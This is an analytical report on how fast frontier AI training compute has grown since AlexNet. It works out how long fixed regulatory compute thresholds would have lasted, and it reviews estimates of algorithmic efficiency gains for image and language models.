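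In May 2024, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many estimates. It found that the training compute of notable models had grown 4.1 times a year since 2010. For models that ranked among the ten largest when they came out, the rate was 5.3 times a year over the whole period but 4.2 after 2018. Including AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master lowered the later rate to 3.3. Epoch AI summarised these results as growth of four to five times a year.

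Epoch AI then checked the summary by projecting forward from GPT-3. Growth of four times a year predicts a largest run of 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, and growth of five times a year predicts 3 × 10^25. The estimate for GPT-4, released that month, is 2 × 10^25. The check was not independent, because the data behind the growth rates included GPT-4. Using only models from before GPT-3, Epoch AI got 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for the largest ones. A legislator setting a threshold in 2020 for the next decade would have had to choose between those rates, and over ten years the difference compounds to a factor of about 2,200.

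Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the training compute of the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold.

### Faster chips, more chips, longer runs and larger budgets

Epoch AI has split the growth since 2018 into three factors. Each year, the chips used in the largest runs became 1.41 times faster, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and training lasted 1.53 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, the number of chips accounts for about 40% of the growth, longer training for a third and faster chips for the rest. Multiplied together, the three factors give annual growth of 3.6 times, somewhat less than the 4.2 times measured directly, because some models lack data on one or more factors. Utilisation may also have risen slightly, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models.

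The whole increase since AlexNet can be divided in the same way. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called GPT-6 Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs (graphics processors), as PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) reports. They belonged to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, whose top speed is about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the 16-bit numbers common in training. OpenAI has not published the utilisation or the length of the run. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of these chips would need about 116 days to perform 10^27 operations. AlexNet's two cards each averaged about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s for five and a half days. The increase is then roughly

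50,000 (more chips) × 2,000 (faster chips) × 21 (longer training) ≈ 2.1 billion.

Part of the gain in speed comes from less precise arithmetic. AlexNet's cards used 32-bit numbers, which take more circuitry to multiply than 16-bit ones, but an operation on either counts as one FLOP.

An NVIDIA H100, a chip from the generation before Blackwell, can sustain about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s in a well-run training job. At that speed it would repeat AlexNet's arithmetic in

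4.7 × 10^17 FLOP ÷ 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s ≈ 1,175 seconds, or about 20 minutes.

At the rental price of $1.80 an hour that Heim and Koessler assume, repeating AlexNet's training run on a modern chip would cost about 60 cents. The run would probably take longer in practice, because AlexNet's layers are too small to use the chip's full capacity.

Cheaper computation explains only a minor part of the growth in training runs. According to Epoch AI, AI chips' performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, while the cost of the largest training runs has risen 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives growth of 5.2 times a year, close to the measured rate. About three quarters of that growth (again on a logarithmic scale) comes from bigger budgets. Performance per dollar also rose unevenly, barely changing until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as buyers moved to Blackwell chips.

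Budgets have nevertheless grown more slowly than some insiders expected. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) cites a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a single run would probably cost close to $1 billion in 2024 and up to $10 billion by 2026. At Grok 4's cost per operation, a run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $1 billion, and newer chips should lower that. On these estimates, the largest runs of 2026 have only just reached the cost he expected for 2024.

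### Are the largest runs still growing as fast?

The record for training compute has risen more slowly than the fivefold trend suggests. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about 48 times that for GPT-4, or threefold growth a year over three and a half years. It is only twice the estimate for Grok 4, which came out 14 months earlier. Each estimate could be off by a factor of about two, so this last comparison is weak evidence by itself.

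The two rates differ partly because Epoch AI fits its trend to the five largest language models at any date, not to the record alone. That trend has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. The record has risen only about 3,300-fold since GPT-3, which was far ahead of most other language models when it appeared. Much of the fivefold growth therefore seems to come from other large models catching up with the leader.

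The growth in training runs also paused in 2025. Fivefold annual growth from GPT-4 would have produced a run of 10^27 FLOP by the time OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, but GPT-5 very likely used less computation than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to new methods of post-training, the training that follows the first large run on general data. These methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the computation in the first stage, so OpenAI could improve its models faster by applying them to a smaller model than by training a bigger one. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how other companies did much the same and also spent heavily on experiments to find better training methods.

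Memory may have been another obstacle. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that the best use of 10^27 FLOP is to train a model that uses about 1.2 trillion parameters for each token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters at a time, so such a model would probably have at least five trillion in total. It would not have fit in the memory of the servers for which OpenAI probably designed GPT-5.

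A chip shortage is a less convincing explanation, at least by the end of the year. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs every month. At that pace, it would complete 10^27 operations in about two months.

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that the pause would be temporary and that GPT-6 would probably need more computation than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that post-training was growing so quickly that it would soon take up a large share of the total, after which further increases would require larger runs overall. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra supports this prediction. OpenAI reached 10^27 FLOP about a year later than it would have with fivefold growth from GPT-4.

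Anthropic may have reached the same level a few months earlier. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess, based on the company's total computing power, that Claude Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov suggests 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the later Mythos 5. If these figures are right, both models are exceptions, because Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP.

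### What power, chips and money allow

The machines for a much larger run already exist. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. If each sustained 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the site could perform 10^27 operations in 19 days and 1.4 × 10^28 in nine months. Meta's Hyperion, which should have the power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, could perform about 3.5 × 10^28 in nine months. On the long-term trend of 4.5-fold growth a year, the largest runs would grow from 10^27 operations at the end of 2026 to 2 × 10^28 at the end of 2028. These two sites could keep the largest runs on that trend until then, but their owners would have to give up nearly all other uses of them, including experiments and serving customers, for most of a year.

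Electricity becomes a tighter limit toward 2030. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that a single campus drawing one to five gigawatts could support a training run of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. The trend reaches 4 × 10^29 FLOP at the end of 2030, slightly above that range. A company could go further by spreading a run over several campuses, and has some time to adjust its plans because a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.

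Longer runs will soon stop adding to the growth in training compute. A run that lasts more than about nine months is usually a poor investment, because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish first. Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach this length around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. If runs then stop getting longer while chips keep improving and increasing in number at the pace measured since 2018, growth in training compute would slow to about 2.4 times a year. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

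The supply of chips would have to keep pace. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The leading developers have expanded faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on computing is rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. They can outpace chip production because most AI chips still belong to other companies or are used for other work. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* warns that within a few years these developers may use so large a share of the chips that their growth depends on total production.

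Producing chips faster would take much more money, and the industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. According to a June 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, spending by the largest cloud companies was on course to exceed their cash inflows by the end of the year. A separate study of Anthropic on the same page concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first constraint on the leading developers.

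Nesov's forecast accounts for several of these limits and a shortage of training text. He expects runs of 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028, close to the long-term trend, but only 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2031. Training compute would grow about 2.2-fold a year between those dates, half the average rate since AlexNet.

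## How long would a threshold based on AlexNet have lasted?

A threshold set in 2012 at 100 times AlexNet's training compute would have stayed above every known model for a little over two years, and one set at 1,000 times for a little over three. A threshold that lasted nearly ten years would have had to be more than three million times AlexNet's compute, and it would have applied to nobody until 2022.

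These lifetimes are for a hypothetical threshold that a regulator set at M times AlexNet's 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP at the end of September 2012, just after the ImageNet contest, and never revised. A formula predicts when the first model should cross the threshold, and the record of actual models shows when one did.

### The lifetime formula

If the largest training run takes C FLOP today and grows g-fold every year, it will take C × g^t FLOP after t years. It reaches a threshold of M × C after T years, when g^T = M. Taking logarithms gives

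T = ln M ÷ ln g.

C cancels out, so the lifetime depends only on the margin M and the growth rate g. Training compute grew by an average factor of 4.5 a year from AlexNet to GPT-6 Astra, which makes ln g about 1.50. At that rate, a threshold with a margin of 5 would last 1.61 ÷ 1.50 ≈ 1.1 years. A margin of 10 would give 1.5 years, 100 would give 3.1 years, and 1,000 would give 4.6 years. Each tenfold increase in the margin adds about a year and a half, and each doubling adds about five and a half months.

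An error in the growth rate changes these lifetimes only a little. At the growth rates Epoch AI recommends, four to five times a year, a margin of 100 lasts between 2.9 and 3.3 years. The error matters much more when a regulator chooses a lifetime and calculates the margin from it, because the growth rate is then raised to the power of the lifetime in years. A threshold meant to last ten years needs a margin of about 1 million at fourfold growth and 10 million at fivefold growth.

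T is the time until a rule first applies to anyone. Some rules, like the 2023 US executive order, are meant to exempt existing models and cover the next generation. If T is long, such a rule applies to no one for years.

### Which models crossed first

The table compares the formula with Epoch AI's estimates for several hundred notable models. The dates are publication dates, so the training runs ended somewhat earlier. The last column gives the first calendar year in which at least five of these models exceeded the threshold, a rough sign that exceeding it had become routine.

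| Multiple of AlexNet | Threshold (FLOP) | Predicted lifetime (years) | Actual lifetime (years) | First model above the threshold | First year with five or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^18 | 1.1 | 0.3 | Google's DistBelief language model, January 2013 | 2014 |
| 10 | 4.7 × 10^18 | 1.5 | 1.9 | VGG, image classifier, September 2014 | 2015 |
| 100 | 4.7 × 10^19 | 3.1 | 2.2 | SNM-skip, language model, December 2014 | 2016 |
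| 1,000 | 4.7 × 10^20 | 4.6 | 3.3 | AlphaGo Lee, Go program, January 2016 | 2019 |
| 10,000 | 4.7 × 10^21 | 6.1 | 4.0 | Google's translation system, September 2016 | 2019 |
| 100,000 | 4.7 × 10^22 | 7.7 | 7.1 | AlphaStar, StarCraft program, October 2019 | 2021 |
| 1 million | 4.7 × 10^23 | 9.2 | 9.0 | Megatron-Turing NLG, language model, October 2021 | 2022 |
| 3.4 million | 1.6 × 10^24 | 10.0 | 9.5 | PaLM, language model, April 2022 | 2022 |

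The formula is off by up to two years in the middle of the table because the record for training compute rises in jumps. For example, a threshold of 100 times AlexNet's compute would have lasted only three months longer than one of 10 times, because SNM-skip appeared that soon after VGG.

The fivefold threshold lasted less than four months because an earlier model had already used more training compute than AlexNet. Epoch AI lists SB-LM, a 2007 language model, at 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, three times AlexNet's compute. The threshold was therefore only 1.7 times SB-LM's compute, and at average growth a margin of that size lasts about four months.

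Three of the dates depend on disputed estimates. Epoch AI's table puts Seq2Seq, a Google translation network from September 2014, at 5.6 × 10^19 FLOP, which would make it the first model past 100 times AlexNet. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which shows the calculations behind its 2018 analysis, gives 7.3 × 10^18. The estimates probably differ because the Seq2Seq team combined several networks into an ensemble, and OpenAI ignored ensembles. AlexNet's 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP also covers only one network, so OpenAI's estimate is the fairer comparison. On that estimate, SNM-skip was the first model past 100 times AlexNet.

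The disagreement over AlphaGo Zero is far larger. Epoch AI once listed AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017, as the first training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Its current table puts AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1/200 of OpenAI's estimate. These outside estimates differ this much even though DeepMind published the program in a leading journal. If OpenAI is right, a threshold set at 100,000 times AlexNet's compute would have lasted five years instead of seven.

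The last doubtful case is FLAN, a Google language model from September 2021. Epoch AI's table lists it at 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which would have put it over the highest threshold seven months before PaLM. But the same table lists LaMDA, a closely related Google model, at less than a fifth of that, so the FLAN entry may be a mistake.

### From the first crossing to routine crossings

A regulator might reasonably want to cover only models close to the largest. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts a model as close to the largest if its training used more than a tenth as much computation as the largest training run. In a typical year since 2010, only about three notable models met that standard.

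Under this definition, every model above a fixed threshold is near the frontier until the largest run reaches ten times the threshold. After that, the rule also starts to catch models that are no longer close. The time between the first crossing and this point is

ln 10 ÷ ln 4.5 ≈ 1.5 years,

and M does not appear in it. A higher threshold therefore starts working later but does not work for longer. In practice, the period has varied a great deal. It lasted three months for the threshold at 10 times AlexNet, eight months for the one at 1,000 times, and three years for the one at 10,000 times, or about one year if OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero is correct.

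Epoch AI lists three models above 1,000 times AlexNet's training compute in 2016, four in 2017 and two in 2018, few enough for a small office to study each one. It lists 15 in 2019. In 2020, more than half of the year's models with a compute estimate were above the threshold. One was a German version of ELECTRA, a language model that the software company deepset trained with the Bavarian State Library. The rule would have treated its developers the same way as OpenAI, whose GPT-3, released that year, took about 220 times as much compute.

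These counts are too low, because Epoch AI's table covers only models that were influential, widely used or among the best at something, and a regulator would have had to deal with obscure models too. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them qualified as notable. The undercount gets worse as a threshold falls further behind the frontier, since fewer of the models just above it attract attention.

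Some important models would still have fallen below the threshold. Training the original 2017 Transformer, whose design underlies today's language models, took only 16 times as much computation as training AlexNet, so a threshold of 100 times AlexNet's computation would not have covered it.

### When one graphics card could cross in a day

A threshold has lost any connection with industrial-scale training once a hobbyist can exceed it overnight. To pass 10 times AlexNet in a day, a card has to sustain

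4.7 × 10^18 FLOP ÷ 86,400 s ≈ 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

A threshold of 5 times AlexNet's compute requires half the speed that the 10-times threshold does, while thresholds of 100 and 1,000 times require 10 and 100 times that speed. The GTX 580s that trained AlexNet averaged about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s each, so a single one would have needed more than three months to reach the 10-times threshold.

Consumer cards took years to close the gap. OpenAI's calculations give the Titan X, a high-end card of 2015, a top speed of 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s and assume that it achieved half of that in one training run. At that rate, a day's work came to about half of AlexNet's training compute. NVIDIA's specifications for later cards, combined with the 40% utilisation that Epoch AI suggests for networks like these, give the following dates:

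- The RTX 3090, released in September 2020, could just pass 5 times AlexNet in a day.
- The RTX 4090, released in October 2022, could pass 10 times AlexNet, with a day's output of about 5.7 × 10^18 FLOP.
- The RTX 5090, released in January 2025, could manage about 15 times AlexNet in a day. It would need six or seven days to reach 100 times and just over two months to reach 1,000 times.

These speeds are for 16-bit numbers, which the GTX 580 could not process faster than 32-bit ones. From the GTX 580 to the RTX 5090, top speed rose by about 40% a year. If that continues, a single card will be able to do more than 100 times AlexNet's training compute in a day by around 2030, and more than 1,000 times by around 2037.

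Individuals therefore reached these thresholds much later than companies did. Research groups began to pass the 10-times threshold routinely in 2015, but a single gaming card could not reach it within a day until 2022. Between those years, the rule would have covered a growing number of universities, start-ups and public institutions, and eventually anyone who could run a few gaming cards for a weekend.

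### The cost of lasting ten years

For a threshold to last ten years at 4.5-fold growth, its margin has to be

4.5^10 ≈ 3.4 million,

which puts it at 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. PaLM, which Google published in April 2022, crossed it with an estimated 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, six months before the ten years were up.

For the first nine and a half years, the rule would have had no effect. Neither AlphaGo, which defeated the world's leading Go players, nor GPT-3, which used about a fifth of the required computation, would have triggered it. The regulator would have received no filings and gained no experience examining models. The legislature might well have closed the office to save money before PaLM arrived.

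The rule would then have covered many more models almost immediately. Epoch AI lists five models above 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022, four of which were PaLM or versions of it that Google had trained further. It lists ten in 2023 and about 35 in 2024, including variants. GPT-4 exceeded the threshold by more than ten times in March 2023, so after eleven months the rule would no longer have covered only models near the frontier.

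A regulator in 2012 also could not have known that the right margin was 3.4 million. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute had doubled every 19.6 months between 1952 and 2011. A careful regulator who extended that trend for ten years would have chosen a margin of about 70, which would have set the threshold at 3.3 × 10^19 FLOP. SNM-skip would have passed that threshold in December 2014, nearly eight years early.

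An official who waited for better data could instead have set the threshold too high. OpenAI's 2018 doubling time of 3.4 months implies that compute would grow 42 billion times over ten years. Applying that growth to OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero gives a threshold of about 6 × 10^33 FLOP, which is several hundred thousand times larger than the largest runs forecasters now expect for 2028.

### Is AlexNet a fair baseline?

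A university team trained AlexNet on two gaming cards, so the compute it used may be a poor guide to what the richest laboratories could have used in 2012. If so, part of the growth in training compute since then is only catching up to what was already possible.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), in *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, estimated how large a training run the same cards could have supported with an unlimited budget. Their simulator models how quickly the chips in a cluster can exchange data, and therefore how much of their speed they keep when thousands work on one model. In the simulation, GTX 580s could have completed a run of 10^26 FLOP in three months without falling much below their best utilisation. The run would have needed 16 million cards, costing around $5 billion at about $300 each. The work would have been split 1,024 ways by training data, 32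 ways by groups of layers and 512 ways within each layer.

By this estimate, the chips of 2012 could have supported a training run about 200 million times larger than AlexNet's. AlexNet's two GTX 580s cost $600, at $300 each. If cost scales in proportion to compute, a run the size of GPT-4's would have taken about $1 billion worth of GTX 580s, compared with the roughly $400 million that Erdil and Besiroglu estimate for the chips OpenAI used. Most of the growth since 2012 was therefore physically possible from the start, but companies had to become willing to pay for it and learn how to use the machines.

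The simulation gives a theoretical upper limit. It assumes ideal conditions, and Erdil and Besiroglu had to guess the network delays between cards. Sixteen million GTX 580s, each rated at 244 watts, would have drawn nearly four gigawatts. Nobody in 2012 had a model design or a text dataset that could have made good use of such a run.

Google's work that year is a better guide to the practical limit. It trained a network on 16,000 processor cores to find patterns in unlabelled images, and the network learned to recognise cats. Epoch AI estimates that this run used 6.0 × 10^17 FLOP, only 1.3 times as much as AlexNet. Google had far more machines, but their general-purpose processors were poorly suited to the work. OpenAI similarly says that runs were small at the time because few laboratories had the software to train on many graphics chips before 2014, and because adding more chips brought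 diminishing returns for the next two years.

AlexNet was close to the largest training run of 2012, but far below what a determined company could have afforded once it had the right software. As companies caught up, the record rose about elevenfold a year between AlexNet and Google's translation system four years later. It then rose 3.3-fold a year up to GPT-6 Astra. Both rates depend on an uncertain figure for the translation system, but even a large error there would leave growth much faster in the first period. Sevilla and colleagues presume that the bigger budgets of large corporations caused the jump in compute that began with AlphaGo.

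AlexNet's narrow purpose raises a separate doubt. It only classified photographs, while most of the first models to cross the thresholds played games or processed language. Counting only image models, the actual lifetimes are closer to the formula:

| Multiple of AlexNet | Predicted lifetime (years) | First image model above the threshold | Actual lifetime (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 | SPPNet, June 2014 | 1.7 |
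| 10 | 1.5 | VGG, September 2014 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 3.1 | Inception v3, December 2015 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | JFT, July 2017 | 4.8 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | ResNeXt-101, May 2018 | 5.6 |

The table leaves out a November 2016 Google project that trained 12,800 small networks in search of a better design. Counting all of them as one run would shorten the lifetime of a threshold set at 1,000 times AlexNet's compute to 4.1 years.

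AlexNet was therefore an ordinary starting point for image recognition. Training runs passed the thresholds sooner than predicted because researchers in other fields found ways to use more computation. A regulator focused on image recognition in 2012 would not have expected the first company to file to have built a language model, or one of the next to have trained a computer to play Go.

### Starting from GPT-3 or GPT-4

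Starting the calculation from a later model excludes the early catch-up growth. GPT-3 and GPT-4 both held the record for training compute when they appeared, and both came from a company already willing to spend heavily. Each column in the table uses the average growth rate from its starting model to GPT-6 Astra. The table shows predicted lifetimes in years, with actual lifetimes in brackets.

| | From AlexNet, September 2012 | From GPT-3, May 2020 | From GPT-4, March 2023 |
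|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of the record | 4.5 times | 3.6 times | 3.0 times |
| Margin of 5 | 1.1 (0.3) | 1.3 (1.9) | 1.5 (1.9) |
| Margin of 10 | 1.5 (1.9) | 1.8 (2.8) | 2.1 (1.9) |
| Margin of 100 | 3.1 (2.2) | 3.6 (3.5) | 4.2 (not yet crossed) |
| Margin of 1,000 | 4.6 (3.3) | 5.4 (4.7) | 6.3 (not yet crossed) |
| Margin needed for ten years | 3.4 million | 370,000 | 60,000 |

PaLM was the first model to pass 5 times GPT-3's training compute, GPT-4 the first to pass 10 times, Gemini 1.0 Ultra 100 times and Grok-3 1,000 times. In February 2025, Grok-3 also became the first model to pass 5 times GPT-4's training compute, and it passed 10 times as well. Its maker, xAI, exceeded the previous record by so much that doubling the threshold from 5 to 10 times would not have delayed the first crossing.

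The predicted lifetimes are 15 to 20% longer from GPT-3 than from AlexNet, and about 35% longer from GPT-4. The actual lifetimes differ more, since a margin of 1,000 lasted 4.7 years after GPT-3 and 3.3 years after AlexNet. Part of this difference comes from GPT-3's unusual lead over other language models, which meant they took longer to reach any threshold set above it.

Nobody has yet trained a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute (2.1 × 10^27 FLOP). GPT-6 Astra used about half that much, and at recent growth rates a training run should pass that level in the first half of 2027. A threshold set at 100 times GPT-4's compute would then have lasted about four years, nearly twice as long as one set at 100 times AlexNet's.

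Using AlexNet as the baseline therefore makes fixed thresholds seem to become obsolete somewhat faster than they do today. The difference is small for the margins a legislature might plausibly choose. Even at the slower growth rate since GPT-4, a threshold set at ten times the training compute of the largest existing model lasts about two years, less time than the EU took to negotiate the AI Act. The baseline matters far more for a rule meant to last a decade. Switching from the growth rate since AlexNet to the rate since GPT-4 lowers the required threshold from 3.4 million times the largest model's compute to 60,000 times.

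Thresholds may last even longer if training runs stop increasing in duration around 2027, as Epoch AI expects. If training compute then grew 2.4 times a year, a margin of 10 would last 2.6 years, a margin of 100 would last 5.3 and a margin of 1,000 would last 7.9. The time between the first run to cross a threshold and the first runs ten times larger would also increase, from a year and a half to 2.6 years, giving a regulator more time to notice that its threshold was out of date.

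## How much less computation does the same ability need as methods improve?

By 2019, a network could match AlexNet's accuracy with about 10^16 FLOP, one forty-fourth of what AlexNet needed. Researchers call this an improvement in algorithmic efficiency, meaning that better methods reach the same performance with less training compute. For language models, most estimates put the improvement at 1.6 to 6 times a year, and a few at 10 or more. Each year, developers can therefore train more capable models below a fixed threshold, even if nobody builds a larger cluster.

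### Retraining later networks to AlexNet's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown began by training AlexNet again from a public copy of its design. Their version had the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test photographs, and they made that figure the target. They then trained later networks on the same collection of photographs and counted the computation each had used when it reached the target. Google's EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed the least. It used about half as many multiply-adds per photograph as AlexNet and, according to its developers, reached the target after 4 passes through the photographs instead of 90. Its training to that point took

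0.39 × 10^9 multiply-adds × 2 × 3 × 1.28 × 10^6 photographs × 4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP.

An H100 sustaining 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s could do this in 30 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for AlexNet's own run.

The table lists the networks that held the efficiency record at some point. Each figure is a saving relative to AlexNet.

| Network | Year | Saving in passes | Saving in operations per photograph | Total saving |
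|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 times | 0.38 times (an increase) | 4.3 times |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 8.2 times | 1.35 times | 11 times |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 3.8 times | 5.5 times | 21 times |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5 times | 5.5 times | 25 times |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22 times | 2.0 times | 44 times |

Hernandez and Brown credit several ideas for these gains, including batch normalisation (rescaling the numbers that pass between layers), connections that skip layers, and automated searches for better designs. Newer networks were not always more efficient. VGG-11 ended up more accurate than AlexNet, but it needed 38% more computation to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

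A 44-fold reduction in seven years means that the required computation halved about every 16 months, or fell 1.7-fold a year. The size of the reduction depends on some details of the method. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have made the reduction 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the later networks adjusted their weights during training, which often made them look two to four times more efficient. But nobody had designed the later networks to reach such a modest target quickly, so careful tuning might have reduced the computation even more.

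The computation needed to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger image network from 2015, fell tenfold in about four years, which is nearly the same pace. The requirement fell faster in translation from English to French, where the 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 system with 61 times less computation, a halving every six months.

### Estimates from published results

Nobody appears to have repeated the AlexNet comparison with networks newer than EfficientNet. The nearest later figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022). Erdil and Besiroglu did not retrain any networks. They fitted a statistical model to published results for more than a hundred image networks to predict accuracy from training compute, the number of training photographs and the year. They estimate that the computation needed for a given accuracy halves every nine months (95%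 confidence interval 4 to 25 months). For networks whose first guess is right 60% of the time, slightly below AlexNet's 63%, their estimate is 7.7 months.

If the compute needed halved every 7.7 months, it would fall about 1,900-fold over seven years, rather than the 44-fold that Hernandez and Brown measured. A network would then have to reach AlexNet's accuracy with 2.5 × 10^14 FLOP of training compute. Even if it saw each photograph only once, it could use only about 32 million multiply-adds per forward pass, a twelfth of what EfficientNet-b0 uses. No network that Hernandez and Brown tested came close to reaching AlexNet's accuracy with so little compute. Their direct measurement is therefore the better guide for that level of accuracy.

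Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AlexNet's accuracy is too easy a target to reveal the full pace of progress. Early networks could reach an easy target with a little more computation, but might have needed an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one. They estimate that the computation needed to reach 88% accuracy halves every 20 days. They also mention better software libraries, but this is a weaker explanation because faster libraries mostly make chips run faster rather than reduce the number of operations.

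For language models, the best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 and compared how well each predicted the next word in standard collections of text. In their statistical model,

prediction error = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective tokens)^β,

where A, B, α and β are constants that they fit to the data. The "effective" quantities are a model's actual parameters and training tokens multiplied by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date. Better methods therefore have the same effect in the formula as a larger model or more text.

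Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed to reach a given prediction error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the computation needed falls by a factor of 2.7 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range, a factor of two to six each year. When Ho and colleagues pooled their ten best-fitting statistical models, the central estimate barely changed, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months.

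Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold, an extrapolation Ho and colleagues call naive. They observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data, and they warn that recent methods may bring little benefit to small models.

### Do the gains appear only at large scale?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this warning in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models, with at most 29 million parameters, and removed modern improvements to see how much more computation the models then needed. They also trained LSTMs, the type of network that most language researchers used before the Transformer.

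At the smallest scale, a modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than an LSTM. Multiplying the gains from the individual improvements gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain, even after including published estimates for changes they had not tested, such as better training text.

However, the Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation, reaching 29-fold at a lower prediction error within the range of the experiments. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a total gain since 2012 of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Nearly all of that gain came from the move from LSTMs to Transformers and a better rule for dividing computation between model size and training text.

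On these figures, a decade of progress cut the computation needed for the same ability only about 20-fold for a run of 10^16 FLOP, but by a factor of thousands for a run of 10^22. High thresholds like those in current law would therefore become obsolete faster than low ones, and small developers would gain less from new methods than large ones. The evidence is thin because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, while the conclusion concerns runs about 100,000 times larger.

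In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better text alone reduced the computation needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, and better recipes alone reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of only about 15, or 1.57 a year.

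This is well below Ho and colleagues' estimate. Patel and Han suggest that their models were too small to benefit from many of the improvements, and that harder benchmarks might have given different results. They also suspect that carefully selecting text matters less for large models, which can learn from poor text without much harm. If so, the gain from selecting text shrinks as models grow, while the Transformer's advantage increases.

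### Why the estimates disagree

The measured rate of improvement depends on which older method researchers use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger Transformers that all use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each token. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. Compared with ordinary Transformers, they are always about twice as efficient, so there is no yearly improvement. A rate measured against the methods of 2012 may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly developers are improving on the methods of 2026.

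Researchers also have too little data on large models. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, gives an extreme example in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million. Statistical models avoid such absurd results by assuming a smooth trend, but their assumptions can also be wrong. Ho's study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, and a critic has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

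Most of the estimates also leave out much of post-training. Epoch AI reports that early reasoning models, which learn in post-training to work through a problem before answering, brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. Ho's best guess is that efficiency across all stages of training improves tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He says the guess could change from one day to the next.

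Other recent estimates fall in between. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured ability by the length of tasks models can complete and estimated 3.5-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put many models on a single scale of capability, and its main method gave sixfold a year. At the high end, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* considers how quickly other developers match an ability a leading model already has. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) still found estimates that differed by a factor of ten.

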